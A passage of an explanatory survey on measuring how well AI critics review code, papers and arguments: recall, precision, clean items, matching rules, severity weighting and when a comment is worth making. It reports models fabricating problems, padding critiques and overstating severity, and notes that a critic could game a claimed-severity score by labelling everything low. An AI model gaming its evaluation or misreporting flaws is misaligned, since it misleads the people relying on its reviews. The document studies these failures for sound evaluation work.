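Recall against human comments varies widely with the subject of the comments. The three tools that Yang and colleagues tested recovered only 1.3% to 3.9% of human reviewers' concerns about instruction files, even though the tools had access to the whole project. Many of the reviewers' concerns were about whether an instruction was necessary, accurate or out of date. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that AI reviews of 20 computer architecture papers recovered most of the human comments. They missed 111, but only 6 of those were major. Neither result gives a general catch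 rate for AI critics, since each measures overlap with a particular group of reviewers.

The number of flaws in each item matters too. In Zeng and colleagues' test, PR-Review caught 38% of the flaws in changes with one reference flaw, but 9% in changes with five or more. A test with one reference flaw per item, like SPECS, may therefore be easier than a test with several.

### Why some items must be clean

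Suppose a critic detects 80% of flawed items and wrongly objects to 10% of clean ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume it makes one comment on each item it objects to, and its comment on a flawed item names the real flaw. Here is how it would do on two sets of 1,000 items.

| | Half the items are flawed | One in twenty is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed items | 500 | 50 |
| Real flaws reported | 400 | 40 |
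| Clean items | 500 | 950 |
| False alarms | 50 | 95 |
| Precision | 400/450 = 89% | 40/135 = 30% |

The critic behaves identically in both columns. Its precision falls because there are far more clean items on which to make a mistake. If b is the share of items that are flawed, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate on clean items, then

precision = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

To reach 89% precision when one item in twenty is flawed, this critic would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to about 0.5%. On a test with no clean items, the critic's precision would be 100%, and the tester would not learn that it raises false alarms. SPECS has this limitation, and so does Kumar's test, which includes only changes that received at least two substantive human comments.

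In Zeng and colleagues' test, PR-Review had a precision of between 30% and 44% on the 500 flawed changes, depending on how many flaws the change contained. With the 500 supposedly clean changes included, its precision fell to 17%. The published figures imply that it made about 670 comments on the flawed changes and 650 on the clean ones, or roughly 1.3 per change in both groups. If only one change in twenty were flawed, the same behaviour would give a precision below 2%.

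It is hard to confirm that a supposedly clean case has no flaws. A lack of complaints proves little, because nobody may have checked. In over 70% of the 2,870 changes that Yang and colleagues studied, nobody had substantively reviewed the instruction files. For short programs with thorough tests, a tester can check the code by running it. But Jin and Chen point out that real reviews often lack thorough tests or a formal specification, so a reviewer has to judge correctness from the code and a description in ordinary language.

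Zeng and colleagues built their clean half from changes in which the model had found no requested corrections. They used SZZ to remove any with a bug that somebody fixed later, and had people check the rest. They also chose clean changes similar in size to the flawed ones, so that a critic couldn't score well by objecting to every large change. They counted any comment on a clean change as false, but they acknowledge that SZZ can miss bugs, so some of those 650 comments may be correct.

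### What counts as the same flaw

Once the known flaws are listed, someone has to decide whether each comment names one of them. Comparing the wording doesn't work, because two people can describe the same bug without sharing a phrase. Zeng and colleagues had three experts choose the better of two reviews in 1,000 pairs, and checked whether automatic methods made the same choices. BLEU, a standard measure of how many short runs of words two texts share, agreed with the experts less often than chance. Asking a model to score each review from 1 to 10 did better. The best method was to have the model check which known flaws each review found, while also counting false alarms. It agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another.

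Scorers also have to decide how close a comment must be to count as a match. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, compared comments from GPT-4 Turbo, a much older OpenAI model, with 447 comments by human reviewers. In a full match, the model recommended the same improvement as the human. In a partial match, it identified the same type of issue in the same place, but was vague or suggested a different solution. For example, a human reviewer might ask the programmer to raise an error in a certain case, while the model only suggests improving the error handling. The model fully matched 45 of the human comments (10%), or 103 (23%) if partial matches are included.

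So the choice of rule more than doubled the measured recall. Other researchers draw the line in other places.

| | What the comment has to share with the reference flaw | Does the suggested fix matter? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | The same concern, in the same direction | No | Two people, who must quote the passage |
| Kumar | The same underlying issue, in the same file or part of the program | It must lead to the same kind of code change | A model |
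| Crupi and colleagues | The same improvement, for a full match | Yes, for a full match | One person, with a second checking |
| Biswas and colleagues | The specific inserted error | Not part of the rule | A model, which must quote the passage |

"In the same direction" excludes comments that mention the right passage but don't object to it. If a human reviewer complained that an instruction was out of date, a critic that praised the instruction would get no credit.

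Scoring also needs a rule for repeated comments. Suppose a critic says in three different ways that the shop's function skips the first order. Counting all three as correct would reward padding. Zeng and colleagues count the reference flaws found, so the three comments count as one hit and the two repeats neither help nor hurt the critic. Kumar pairs each human comment with at most one of the critic's comments and applies a separate penalty for redundancy.

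Human judges are slow and don't always agree. Crupi and colleagues disagreed about 99 of their 447 comparisons before discussing them. A model is much cheaper. Zeng and colleagues could use one to mark a tool's reviews of all 1,000 changes for about $1.57.

They checked the model judges using Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was between 0.71 and 0.87 for every pair of judges, human or machine, when they decided whether a review had found a reference flaw. Biswas and colleagues had people check 40 of their judge's verdicts, and the checkers agreed with 39. Models, like people, seem reliable when they only have to look for a known flaw.

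### Splitting comments into claims

A comment can match a reference flaw and also make a false claim. Suppose a critic writes that the shop's loop "starts at 1, so it skips the first order and crashes if there is only one order". The loop does skip the first order, but with only one order the function returns 0 instead of crashing.

An early way of handling this came from Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*. Their method, MetaCritique, breaks a critique into "atomic information units", the smallest statements that make sense by themselves. It works in three steps:

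1. GPT-4 writes a reference answer to the original question and a reference critique of the answer under review.
2. GPT-4 splits both the reference critique and the critique being tested into units.
3. GPT-4 checks each unit of the tested critique for truth, and checks whether the tested critique states or implies each unit of the reference critique.

Precision is the share of the tested critique's units that are true, and recall is the share of the reference units that the critique covers. The comment about the loop might split into three units: the loop starts at 1, it skips the first order, and it crashes on a single order. Two of these are true, so the comment's precision is 67%.

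Sun and colleagues had people label the same units, and GPT-4's labels were right 85% to 89% of the time, about as often as another person's. MetaCritique's F1 on critiques written by models correlated at 0.89 with the F1 computed from the human labels. A single overall mark from GPT-4 correlated at only 0.39.

But the people who supplied those labels worked from the references that GPT-4 had written, so the agreement doesn't show that the references were complete. GPT-4's reference critiques averaged about seven units and human critiques about three, which makes it hard for a person to score well on recall. Human critiques had the highest precision of any critic tested, at 83%, but a recall of only 61%. A critic that tended to raise the same points as GPT-4 would have an advantage. Sun and colleagues also concede that collecting every valid criticism is very hard for creative tasks.

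MetaCritique's precision also doesn't penalize nitpicks, since a trivial remark can still be true. A critic that explains one flaw in five true statements gets credit for five units, which can offset a false claim elsewhere. The method is best at finding a false claim inside an otherwise good comment, and much less useful for deciding whether the comment was worth making.

### Comments that match nothing

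A comment that matches no reference flaw may describe an invented problem, a trivial one, or a real one that the key lacks. The simplest policy is to count all such comments as false, as Zeng and colleagues do. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* also calls AI comments that match no human concern "false alarms", and finds between 4 and 54 of them per paper.

In a study by Crupi and colleagues, 1,189 of GPT-4 Turbo's 1,290 comments didn't match a human comment even partially. The researchers inspected 292 of these.

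| What the unmatched comment turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| Meaningful: it pointed to a real quality issue | 115 |
| Not meaningful | 68 |
| Generic: it asked the programmer to double-check, suggested possible extra work or just summarised the change | 86 |
| The researchers couldn't tell | 23 |

One of the meaningful comments caught a bug that the human reviewer had missed. The code was supposed to shorten two lists of website names if they were too long. When the second list was too long, the code shortened it but stored the result under the first list's name, overwriting the first list and leaving the second at full length. If scoring treated the key as complete, this useful comment would count as a false alarm.

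If the sample is representative, about 470 of the 1,189 unmatched comments were meaningful. The model's precision would then be about 44%, instead of the 8% obtained by counting only comments that matched a human one. The 44% is uncertain because the researchers weren't developers of these projects, and a meaningful comment isn't always important enough to act on.

Zeng and colleagues got a less favourable result when they inspected 100 of PR-Review's unmatched comments about how the code behaves. They attributed 48% to the tool's failure to consider the surrounding code. In one case, it warned that a line might fail if a variable held the wrong type of data, even though the same change ensured that it held the right type. Another 17% flagged a modification as risky just because it was large, 16% were too vague to act on, and 13% were made without knowledge of the project's conventions. None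 of the categories they named covered correct comments that were missing from the key. But they were looking for causes of false alarms, so they may have been less inclined to ask whether a comment was right.

Testers can't always sort unmatched comments into true and false. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Their most common complaints included that the AI had missed the norms of the field (54 remarks) and that it had called something missing when the paper explicitly stated it (37 remarks). AI comments of the second kind are hallucinated problems, which anyone can confirm by finding the passage. Comments of the first kind are harder to classify. One scientist accepted an AI criticism as valid but added that many recent papers had used the same method. A tester could reasonably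 call that criticism a real flaw, a nitpick or a false alarm.

Pereira and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by giving credit for useful comments that aren't in the key. But someone then has to judge whether a comment is useful, which is less clear-cut than checking whether it matches the key.

### Confirmed, plausible and fabricated

Kumar's test has a separate label for comments that the key can't settle. A model, GPT-5.2, gives each comment one of three labels:

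- Confirmed: a human reviewer raised the same issue.
- Plausible: the comment is a reasonable and factually correct remark about the code, but no human reviewer made it.
- Fabricated: the comment refers to code that isn't there, describes a bug that doesn't exist or gets a fact wrong.

Only fabricated comments count as hallucinated problems. This is fairer to a critic that finds a flaw the human reviewers missed, but the "plausible" category includes both such flaws and nitpicks about variable names.

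Kumar then combines several measures into one score for each code change:

score = 0.40 × recall + 0.25 × precision + 0.15 × similarity + 0.10 × actionability + 0.05 × efficiency − 0.25 × fabricated share − 0.15 × redundancy − 0.10 × excess plausible comments

Similarity is how close the matched comments are in meaning to the human ones. Actionability is how easily a programmer could act on the critique. It falls by 80% if no comment is confirmed. Efficiency is the share of all comments that are confirmed. The last penalty applies only when more than 70% of the comments are plausible, which discourages a critic from padding its critique with true remarks. Scores below 0 become 0, and scores above 1 become 1.

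The weights reflect a view about which mistakes are worse. Suppose the key has four flaws and the critique has five comments. Finding one more flaw raises recall by 25 percentage points, which adds 0.10 to the score. Replacing a plausible comment with a fabricated one raises the fabricated share by 20 points, which lowers the score by 0.05. On these two terms alone, finding one more real flaw offsets two more fabricated comments. A tester who thinks false alarms do more harm than this would need different weights.

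When averaging scores, Kumar also weights each change by the logarithm of one plus its number of human comments. A change with 25 comments counts about 2.3 times as much as one with three.

A single score can hide large differences in how often models fabricate problems. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had overall scores of 0.153 and 0.152, but 35% of Haiku's comments were fabricated, compared with 23% of Sonnet's, averaged over three settings with different amounts of context. With only the changed code in view, Haiku found 31% of the issues that people had raised and Sonnet found 30%. Both models were instructed to aim for four to six issues per change, which may have led them to pad their critiques, although they were also instructed not to invent anything.

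All of this depends on the judge applying the labels correctly. To check, Kumar took 30 of the judge's decisions, ten for each label, and applied the written rules again without seeing its verdicts. The labels agreed in 83.3% of cases, or 25 out of 30. With three equally common labels, two judges choosing at random would agree a third of the time, so

kappa = (0.833 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.75

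That is good agreement, but it comes from only 30 decisions, so the 95% interval for the agreement rate is wide, from about 66% to 93%, or a kappa of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 127 comments that GPT-5.2 had already labelled, the two models agreed on 78.7% of them (kappa 0.62). These checks show that the judge follows the rules reasonably well. They can't show whether a plausible comment was worth a programmer's time, because the rules don't cover that.

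### One critique under two rules

Suppose a human reviewer recorded only two flaws in the shop's function: the loop skips the first order, and the last line divides by the number of all orders, including refunded ones. The function also crashes on an empty list, but the reviewer didn't notice, so that flaw isn't in the key. A critic then writes six comments.

A strict rule gives credit only to comments that precisely identify a flaw in the key. A lenient rule also accepts vague descriptions of those flaws and comments that identify other flaws someone has verified. Both rules count nitpicks as noise.

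| | Comment | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The loop starts at 1 and skips the first order. | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | The average looks wrong when some orders are refunded. | False: it doesn't identify the division | Correct |
| 3 | An empty list makes the program crash. | False: not in the key | Correct |
| 4 | `total` would be clearer as `total_price`. | Noise | Noise |
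| 5 | The loop runs past the end of the list. | False | False |
| 6 | Dividing whole numbers throws away the cents. | False | False |
| | **Precision** | **1/6 = 17%** | **3/6 = 50%** |

Precision triples and recall rises, although the critique hasn't changed. Under the strict rule, the critic has found one of the two listed flaws, or 50%. Under the lenient rule, the empty-list crash is added to the key once somebody has confirmed it, and the critic has found all three flaws.

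Under Kumar's labels, comment 1 would be confirmed and comments 5 and 6 would be fabricated. Comments 3 and 4 would both be plausible, even though one reports a crash and the other a matter of taste. Comment 2 could be confirmed or plausible, depending on whether the judge thought it would lead a programmer to correct the division.

Adding the crash to the key also changes the scores of other critics. A critic that found only the two original flaws drops from 100% recall to 67%, so the tester has to rescore every critic. The larger key still favours the critics that helped to build it, because it includes the flaws they found. If a critic joins the comparison later and finds a fourth real flaw, that flaw counts as a false alarm until somebody checks it.

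## Weighting flaws by severity

Suppose a shop's payment page has five known flaws. The critical one is that it charges some customers twice, and the other four are low-severity, such as a date in the wrong format. One critic reports only the double charge, and another reports only the other four. The second critic's plain recall is four times as high, but the shop would surely prefer the first critic.

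Severity weighting gives each flaw a number of points according to how serious it is:

weighted recall = points for the flaws caught / points for all reference flaws

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026), a comparison of models for code review, gives a critical flaw 4 points, a high-severity one 2, a medium one 1 and a low one 0.5. On this scale, the payment page's flaws are worth 4 + 4 × 0.5 = 6 points.

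| | Plain recall | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|
| Catches only the critical flaw | 1/5 = 20% | 4/6 = 67% |
| Catches only the four low-severity flaws | 4/5 = 80% | 2/6 = 33% |

These weights double at each level, so one critical flaw counts as much as eight low ones. If the page had eight low-severity flaws, the two critics would tie at 50%.

The result also depends on who labels the flaws. If the tester had called the double charge "high" instead of "critical", the critics in the table would tie at 50%. If the tester had called it "medium", the critic that missed it would win by 67% to 33%. A tester who reports a weighted score should therefore also report the unweighted score and the recall at each severity level.

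### A comparison in which weighting changed the order

Kumar, Bararia and Raj tested five models on 150 pieces of code. They made 100 of these by planting common bugs, such as a missing security check, in short programs. The other 50 came from real bug fixes in eight large open-source projects. Each model had to give the location, type and severity of every problem it reported.

A program matched the reports to the known bugs by file, line number and type. Claude Opus 4.6 decided the unclear cases and could award half a match. The researchers published severity-weighted scores for only two of the five models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger, more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6.

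| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 29.3% | 24.8% |
| Precision | 48.6% | 55.8% |
| F1 | 36.5% | 34.3% |
| Severity-weighted F1 | 48.5% | 54.3% |

Haiku led Sonnet by about two points on plain F1, but Sonnet led by about six on weighted F1. Kumar and colleagues still conclude that Haiku is the better reviewer and recommend it as the main model for code review. A team that cares mostly about critical bugs could conclude from the same table that Sonnet is better.

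It isn't clear why the order changed. If Kumar and colleagues weighted recall but not precision, the published scores imply a weighted recall of about 48% for Haiku and 53% for Sonnet. Sonnet would then have found fewer bugs but more of the serious ones. However, Haiku's recall was at least as high as Sonnet's in every category of bug, including security, where both caught 69.6%. Sonnet would therefore have had to find the more serious bugs within the categories where it found fewer. Alternatively, the weighting may also have applied to false alarms and lowered Haiku's score more. The researchers don't give a rule for weighting false alarms, so it isn't possible to tell from the figures which explanation is right.

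The comparison has other weaknesses. Both models did well on the planted bugs and very badly on the real ones, where Haiku's F1 was 6.6% and Sonnet's 5.0%, so the combined scores mostly reflect planted bugs. The researchers treated each passage that a fix removed or changed as the location of a real bug, but they acknowledge that some of these changes may only have tidied the code. The changed lines also don't show how serious a bug was. One of the researchers works for VibeOps, which makes a code review product, and every model used that product's prompt. The reversal is good evidence that weighting can change a ranking, but weak evidence that Sonnet is better at finding serious bugs.

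### What a false alarm should weigh

People can disagree about how severe a real flaw is, but a hallucinated problem has no severity to base a weight on. This doesn't affect weighted recall, which only counts real flaws, but weighted precision also requires a weight for each false alarm.

Suppose the critic that caught the double charge also reports two problems that aren't there, and rates one critical and the other low-severity. Its weighted recall is still 67%, but its precision depends on how the scoring rule weights false alarms.

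| Rule for false alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Use the severity the critic claimed | 4 / (4 + 4 + 0.5) = 47% | 55% |
| Give every false alarm 1 point | 4 / (4 + 1 + 1) = 67% | 67% |
| Leave precision unweighted | 1/3 = 33% | 44% |

Weighting a false alarm by its claimed severity comes closest to reflecting the harm done, since a programmer who reads about a critical security hole may stop a release to look into it. But a critic could reduce its penalty by labeling every problem low severity. A fixed weight prevents this, but then a false report of a security hole gets the same penalty as a false report of a spelling mistake. A fixed weight can also be too lenient. If a false alarm counts for 1 point and a critical flaw for 4, a critic that catches one critical flaw can invent four problems and still have a precision of 50%. Leaving precision unweighted removes the need to choose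 a weight for false alarms, but F1 then combines a recall measured in points with a precision measured in comments.

Researchers have mostly left false alarms unweighted. The composite score in *SWE-PRBench*, for example, penalises every fabricated comment equally. In *CR-Bench*, the forerunner of CR-Bench-v2, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) asked their critics to label each comment high, medium or low. But the judging model didn't receive those labels, and it grouped invented, irrelevant and insignificant comments as "noise".

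### Whether critics catch the serious bugs

Pereira and colleagues broke down recall by severity. They traced real bugs in open-source Python projects back to the changes that introduced them, then asked critics to review those changes. A model labelled each bug's severity from the original bug report and the fix. The smaller, manually checked version of the test has 174 bugs.

Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, each reviewed code changes in two ways. In one, the model reviewed the change once. In the other, called Reflexion, it then reread the code to look for bugs it had missed. All four combinations caught the largest share of high-severity bugs and the smallest share of low-severity ones. Their weighted recall would therefore be higher than their plain recall, which ranged from 18% to 33%.

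Encouragingly, the bugs the critics missed most often mattered least. But only about 7% of the bugs (roughly 12) were low-severity, so catching one more would raise recall on them by about 8 percentage points. The severity labels also describe how a bug affected users, which a critic can't always foresee from the code.

Rereading the code raised GPT-5.2's recall from 27.0% to 32.8%, or from 47 bugs to 57, but it also raised the share of comments that were noise from 16% to 34%. The published rates imply about 160 more noisy comments across the 174 changes, or about 16 for each extra bug found. That may be acceptable if the ten extra bugs would have lost customers' data, but not if they affected only rare cases. Pereira and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 with rereading did best on high-severity bugs, but their ratio of useful comments to noise gives a data-loss bug the same weight as a valid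 remark about style.

### The concerns that decided a paper's fate

In peer review, the decision on a paper is some evidence of which criticisms mattered. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) used this to test AI reviews of 48 AI safety papers, half of which had been accepted by major conferences. Human reviewers had raised 670 concerns about these papers.

Jin's method, which relies on models to extract and match the concerns, gives each one a severity:

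- Fatal: it would invalidate the paper's central claim, such as an error in a core proof.
- Major: it substantially undermines a central claim, such as a missing comparison with an essential alternative.
- Moderate: it weakens the paper without undermining its main contribution.
- Minor: it affects only things like notation or missing citations.

A separate label records whether a concern was decisive. The area chair weighs the reviews and the authors' replies and explains the decision. A human concern counts as a decisive blocker if the area chair treated it as a reason for rejection. There were 79 of these. An AI concern counts as decisive if the review presented it as a reason to reject the paper, for example by listing it under "reasons for rejection". Words like "fundamental" can also count towards the label.

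Jin tested six combinations of review system and model, using four systems, two of them with two models each. One system uses a single prompt. The reviewer from AI Scientist, a project to automate research, revises its own review. OpenAIReview works through the paper in stages, and MARG uses several cooperating agents. Because GPT-4o is an old model, the differences between the combinations are more useful than the scores.

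| System and model | Recall, all concerns | Recall, decisive concerns | AI concerns wrongly marked decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, Claude Opus | 44% | 68% | 49% |
| AI Scientist, Claude Opus | 44% | 65% | 36% |
| OpenAIReview, Claude Opus | 17% | 22% | 37% |
| Single prompt, GPT-4o | 25% | 26% | 25% |
| AI Scientist, GPT-4o | 22% | 37% | 55% |
| MARG, GPT-4o | 27% | 31% | 10% |

The two recall columns cover rejected papers, and the last column covers accepted ones. Every combination had higher recall on decisive concerns than on concerns in general, by 1 to 24 percentage points. Three of the six had slightly higher recall on concerns that the area chair considered resolved than on decisive ones. Plain recall would not show this because it counts both kinds equally.

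### How close two severity ratings must be

A critic can find the right concern but misjudge how much it matters. To measure this, a tester has to decide how far apart two severity ratings must be to count as different. Jin compared three rules on 219 pairs of matching human and AI concerns.

| Rule | Same severity | AI rated it lower | AI rated it higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: the levels must be identical | 38% | 44% | 17% |
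| Hybrid: one level apart is close enough, unless either rating is fatal | 66% | 27% | 6% |
| Tolerant: one level apart is always close enough | 76% | 21% | 3% |

Agreement is twice as high under the tolerant rule as under the strict one, so most disagreements under the strict rule were between neighbouring levels. Jin used the hybrid rule for the main results.

These rules don't affect recall, which depends only on how similar two concerns must be to match. In the same sample, recall was 15% when only exact matches counted, 33% when partial matches also counted, and 41% when concerns on related topics counted too. Recall on decisive concerns was higher, at 27%, 58% and 72% respectively. The finding that critics do better on decisive concerns therefore doesn't depend on a generous matching rule, at least in this sample.

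### Overstated severity

Under all three rules, the AI understated severity more often than it overstated it. But those figures cover only concerns that a human had also raised. A critic can also exaggerate a concern that no human thought worth mentioning, and Jin's false decisive rate includes these. It is the share of all the AI's concerns about accepted papers that the AI presented as reasons to reject:

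false decisive rate = concerns wrongly marked decisive / all AI concerns on accepted papers

Jin assumes that an accepted paper has no decisive flaws, so calling a flaw in one decisive counts as a mistake unless the authors had resolved the concern in discussion but not yet fixed it in the version the AI read.

A human reviewer of one accepted paper noted, as a moderate concern, that the authors hadn't formally validated their method for estimating the main measure. The authors later resolved this. The single-prompt system running on Claude Opus wrote that the estimate "does not approximate the theoretical quantity it claims to measure" and treated the problem as a fatal flaw. The system gets full credit on recall because it found the problem, so detecting the exaggeration requires a separate measure of severity.

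The same system marked 49% of its concerns about accepted papers as decisive, and 52% of its concerns about rejected ones. The rates are so close that an author could learn little from the label.

Some of this may come from the way Jin assigned the labels. The single-prompt system's prompt asks for possible reasons for rejection in every review, and anything listed there tends to count as decisive. But the same prompt gave a rate of only 25% with GPT-4o, so the format can't fully explain the result. The assumption about accepted papers is also imperfect, because conferences sometimes accept papers with serious flaws, and a critic that correctly identified one would be penalised.

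Nitpicking can also improve a review's false decisive rate. If a review of an accepted paper has six concerns and wrongly marks three as decisive, its rate is 50%. Adding six trivial remarks lowers the rate to 25%, even though the three exaggerated concerns remain. Jin therefore also calculated the rate for only the three most severe concerns in each review. MARG's rate rose from 10% to 28%, so its many minor concerns partly explain its low overall rate. The two systems with the highest recall had rates of at least 90% on this measure.

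Unlike most researchers, Jin also uses claimed severity to judge unmatched concerns, counting one on an accepted paper as harmful if the AI called it fatal or major. For example, OpenAIReview claimed that a proof in one accepted paper was wrong and supported this with an invented counterexample. That is much worse than an extra suggestion to test the method on longer tasks, but the two would count the same if severity were ignored. A concern counted as harmful may still be correct, though. When people checked 200 unmatched concerns from another AI reviewer, many were legitimate.

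Overstated severity needs its own score because neither recall nor precision detects it. Suppose a critic says that `total` in the shop's averaging function would be clearer as `total_price`, and calls this a critical flaw. The comment is true, so a precision score that accepts nitpicks would count it as correct. Giving credit according to the critic's own label would be worse, since the critic could raise its score by calling everything critical. It is safer to give credit according to the reference severity and record separately how often the critic's label was too high or too low. Labels that are too low also matter, because they may lead a reader to skip a serious flaw. In one review of an accepted paper, the AI Scientist system found 64% of the human reviewers' concerns but still recommended rejection, after exaggerating a minor presentation problem and playing down a major problem with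 the method.

### Arguments without an answer key

For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) had people judge objections directly, because a philosophical argument has no failing test or list of bug fixes to show which objections are serious. They collected 951 critiques, about half written by models, of short texts on subjects such as ethics, politics and AI safety. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several measures.

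| Measure | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can work out exactly what the critique is arguing |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique adds nothing to its argument |

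They also recorded whether the critique kept to a single issue, and gave it an overall score.

Centrality resembles severity, since it measures how much an objection would weaken a position if the objection were right. Strength measures how far the objection succeeds. Their product is the extent to which the critique refutes the position. A product of 0.25 means someone who had found the position convincing should lose a quarter of their confidence in it.

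Cooper and colleagues use only this product when they compare a model's ratings with a person's, because raters often can't agree on how to divide the credit between centrality and strength. Suppose a critique says that a voting system is bad because it fails a certain test, but the test isn't important. One rater might give the critique high centrality and low strength because it attacks the central claim, that the system is good, but fails to refute it. Another might give it low centrality and high strength because it refutes a minor claim, that the system passes the test. The product reflects the raters' agreement about how much damage the critique does.

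One critique in the dataset responds to a position in favor of approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like. One of the position's several arguments is that voters can be honest without having to think strategically. The critique gives the example of a voter, Alice, who likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If Alice is confident that C will lose but worries that B might beat A, she has to think strategically and vote only for A, even though she approves of both. Four people rated this critique.

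| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Correctness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

Cooper and Finnveden divided the credit very differently, but their products were almost the same. Three of the four raters considered every claim in the critique correct, and all four found it clear and free of dead weight. Yet none gave it more than 0.35 overall, because approval voting could still be a good system for the other reasons. A nitpick would score even lower. According to the instructions for raters, a critique can be perfectly correct and still very bad if it makes only irrelevant or trivial points.

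An objection can also be central and wrong. Another position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise is only about what she believes, so it is factual. All three raters gave the critique 1 for centrality and 0 or 0.1 for strength. Claude Opus 4 treated the objection as correct and gave the critique 0.9 for strength and 0.9 overall.

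A hallucinated problem has no strength as an objection, so it adds nothing to the product, however serious it would have been if real. It doesn't lower the product either. Under the rubric, a critique with one good argument and nine bad ones should usually get the same product as the good argument alone. The bad arguments instead lower the scores for correctness and overall quality. According to the instructions, a perfect refutation might score only 0.5 overall, rather than 1, if it appears in an unclear critique full of errors.

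These scores still depend on judgment. In a trial with 52 critiques, the raters worked separately, then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences. They settled most of the large disagreements, usually by finding that they had interpreted a text differently, but three remained. One was about whether a person born without legs is less free than someone who can walk. The raters disagreed about how intuitive the example was, and had originally given that critique overall scores ranging from 0.35 to 0.78.

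## Deciding how much the critic should say

McAleese and colleagues could make CriticGPT say more or less, but they didn't know which setting was best. In December 2025, another team at OpenAI published a rule for choosing. Trębacz and colleagues weigh the benefit of a comment against the time it takes to check and the harm it does if it is wrong. A comment is worth making when

P(correct) × cost saved > cost of checking + P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

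P(correct) is the chance that the comment is right, and P(incorrect) is the chance that it is wrong. The cost of a false alarm is the harm it does beyond the time spent checking it, for example when a programmer believes it and changes code that already worked.

### The threshold for one comment

Write p for P(correct), S for the cost saved, V for the cost of checking (verification) and F for the cost of a false alarm. The rule then gives the lowest probability at which a comment is worth making, p*:

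p × S > V + (1 − p) × F

p × (S + F) > V + F

p > p* = (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose catching a bug in review saves the team 60 minutes, a comment takes 5 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 10. Then p* = 15/70 = 21%, so the critic should report the bug if the chance that it's real is above 21%, even if the comment is probably wrong. For a nitpick that saves 3 minutes, p* = 15/13 = 115%. No probability is that high, so the nitpick isn't worth reporting even when it is certainly true. The same is true of any flaw that wastes less time than reading about it would. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a code comment in a personal research notebook.

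Here is the rule applied to five comments on the shop's averaging function, with invented probabilities.

| Comment | Chance it is right | Minutes saved if right | Threshold | Expected gain in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loop skips the first order. | 95% | 60 | 21% | +51.5 |
| An empty list makes the program crash. | 60% | 60 | 21% | +27 |
| The loop runs past the end of the list. | 30% | 60 | 21% | +6 |
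| Dividing whole numbers throws away the cents. | 10% | 60 | 21% | −8 |
| `total` would be clearer as `total_price`. | 100% | 3 | 115% | −2 |

The critic should make the first three comments. The third describes a hallucinated problem, but including it was reasonable because it had a 30% chance of being right.

The threshold applies to the least certain comment, while precision depends on all of them, so the threshold is not a target for precision. The three reported comments have an average chance of 62% of being right, so a critic using a 21% threshold could still have a precision well above 21%. The threshold also falls as a flaw becomes more serious, from 50% for a flaw that wastes 20 minutes to 2.5% for one that wastes 10 hours. A single cut-off for every comment would therefore hide some serious warnings or let through some nitpicks.

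### What the rule leaves out

The rule judges each comment separately, but false alarms add up. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people will bypass a reviewer that is slow or noisy, and it then catches nothing. A team could include this risk in the time it counts as lost to each false alarm. Suppose each one has a 1% chance of making a programmer stop reading the critic's comments, and those comments would have saved another 2,000 minutes. That adds an average of 20 minutes to the time lost per false alarm and raises the threshold for the 60-minute bug from 21% to 39%. Nobody knows these numbers well, and the tenth false alarm in a week probably does more damage than the first.

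If two comments describe the same bug, the second saves nothing. A comment also saves less if the project's tests would have caught the bug anyway.

The rule also needs accurate probabilities. If a critic gives a 30% chance to comments that are right only 10% of the time, each comment will appear to save 6 minutes on average when it actually wastes 8. OpenAI's team made what they call an opinionated guess about the right balance, and let users adjust it.

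### More willing to object, or better at finding flaws

A critic can catch more flaws either because it objects more readily or because it is better at telling flawed work from sound work. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, measures the two separately.

Imagine that the critic gives each piece of work a suspicion score and objects when the score passes a cut-off. Flawed work tends to score higher, but the scores of flawed and sound work overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means the critic is reluctant to object, and a negative c means it objects readily. Both come from the hit rate, which is the share of flawed items the critic objects to, and the false alarm rate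 on sound items:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate))

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. The table shows four invented critics.

| Critic | d′ | c | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Precision if half the items are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | +0.5 | 69% | 7% | 91% |
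| Neutral | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
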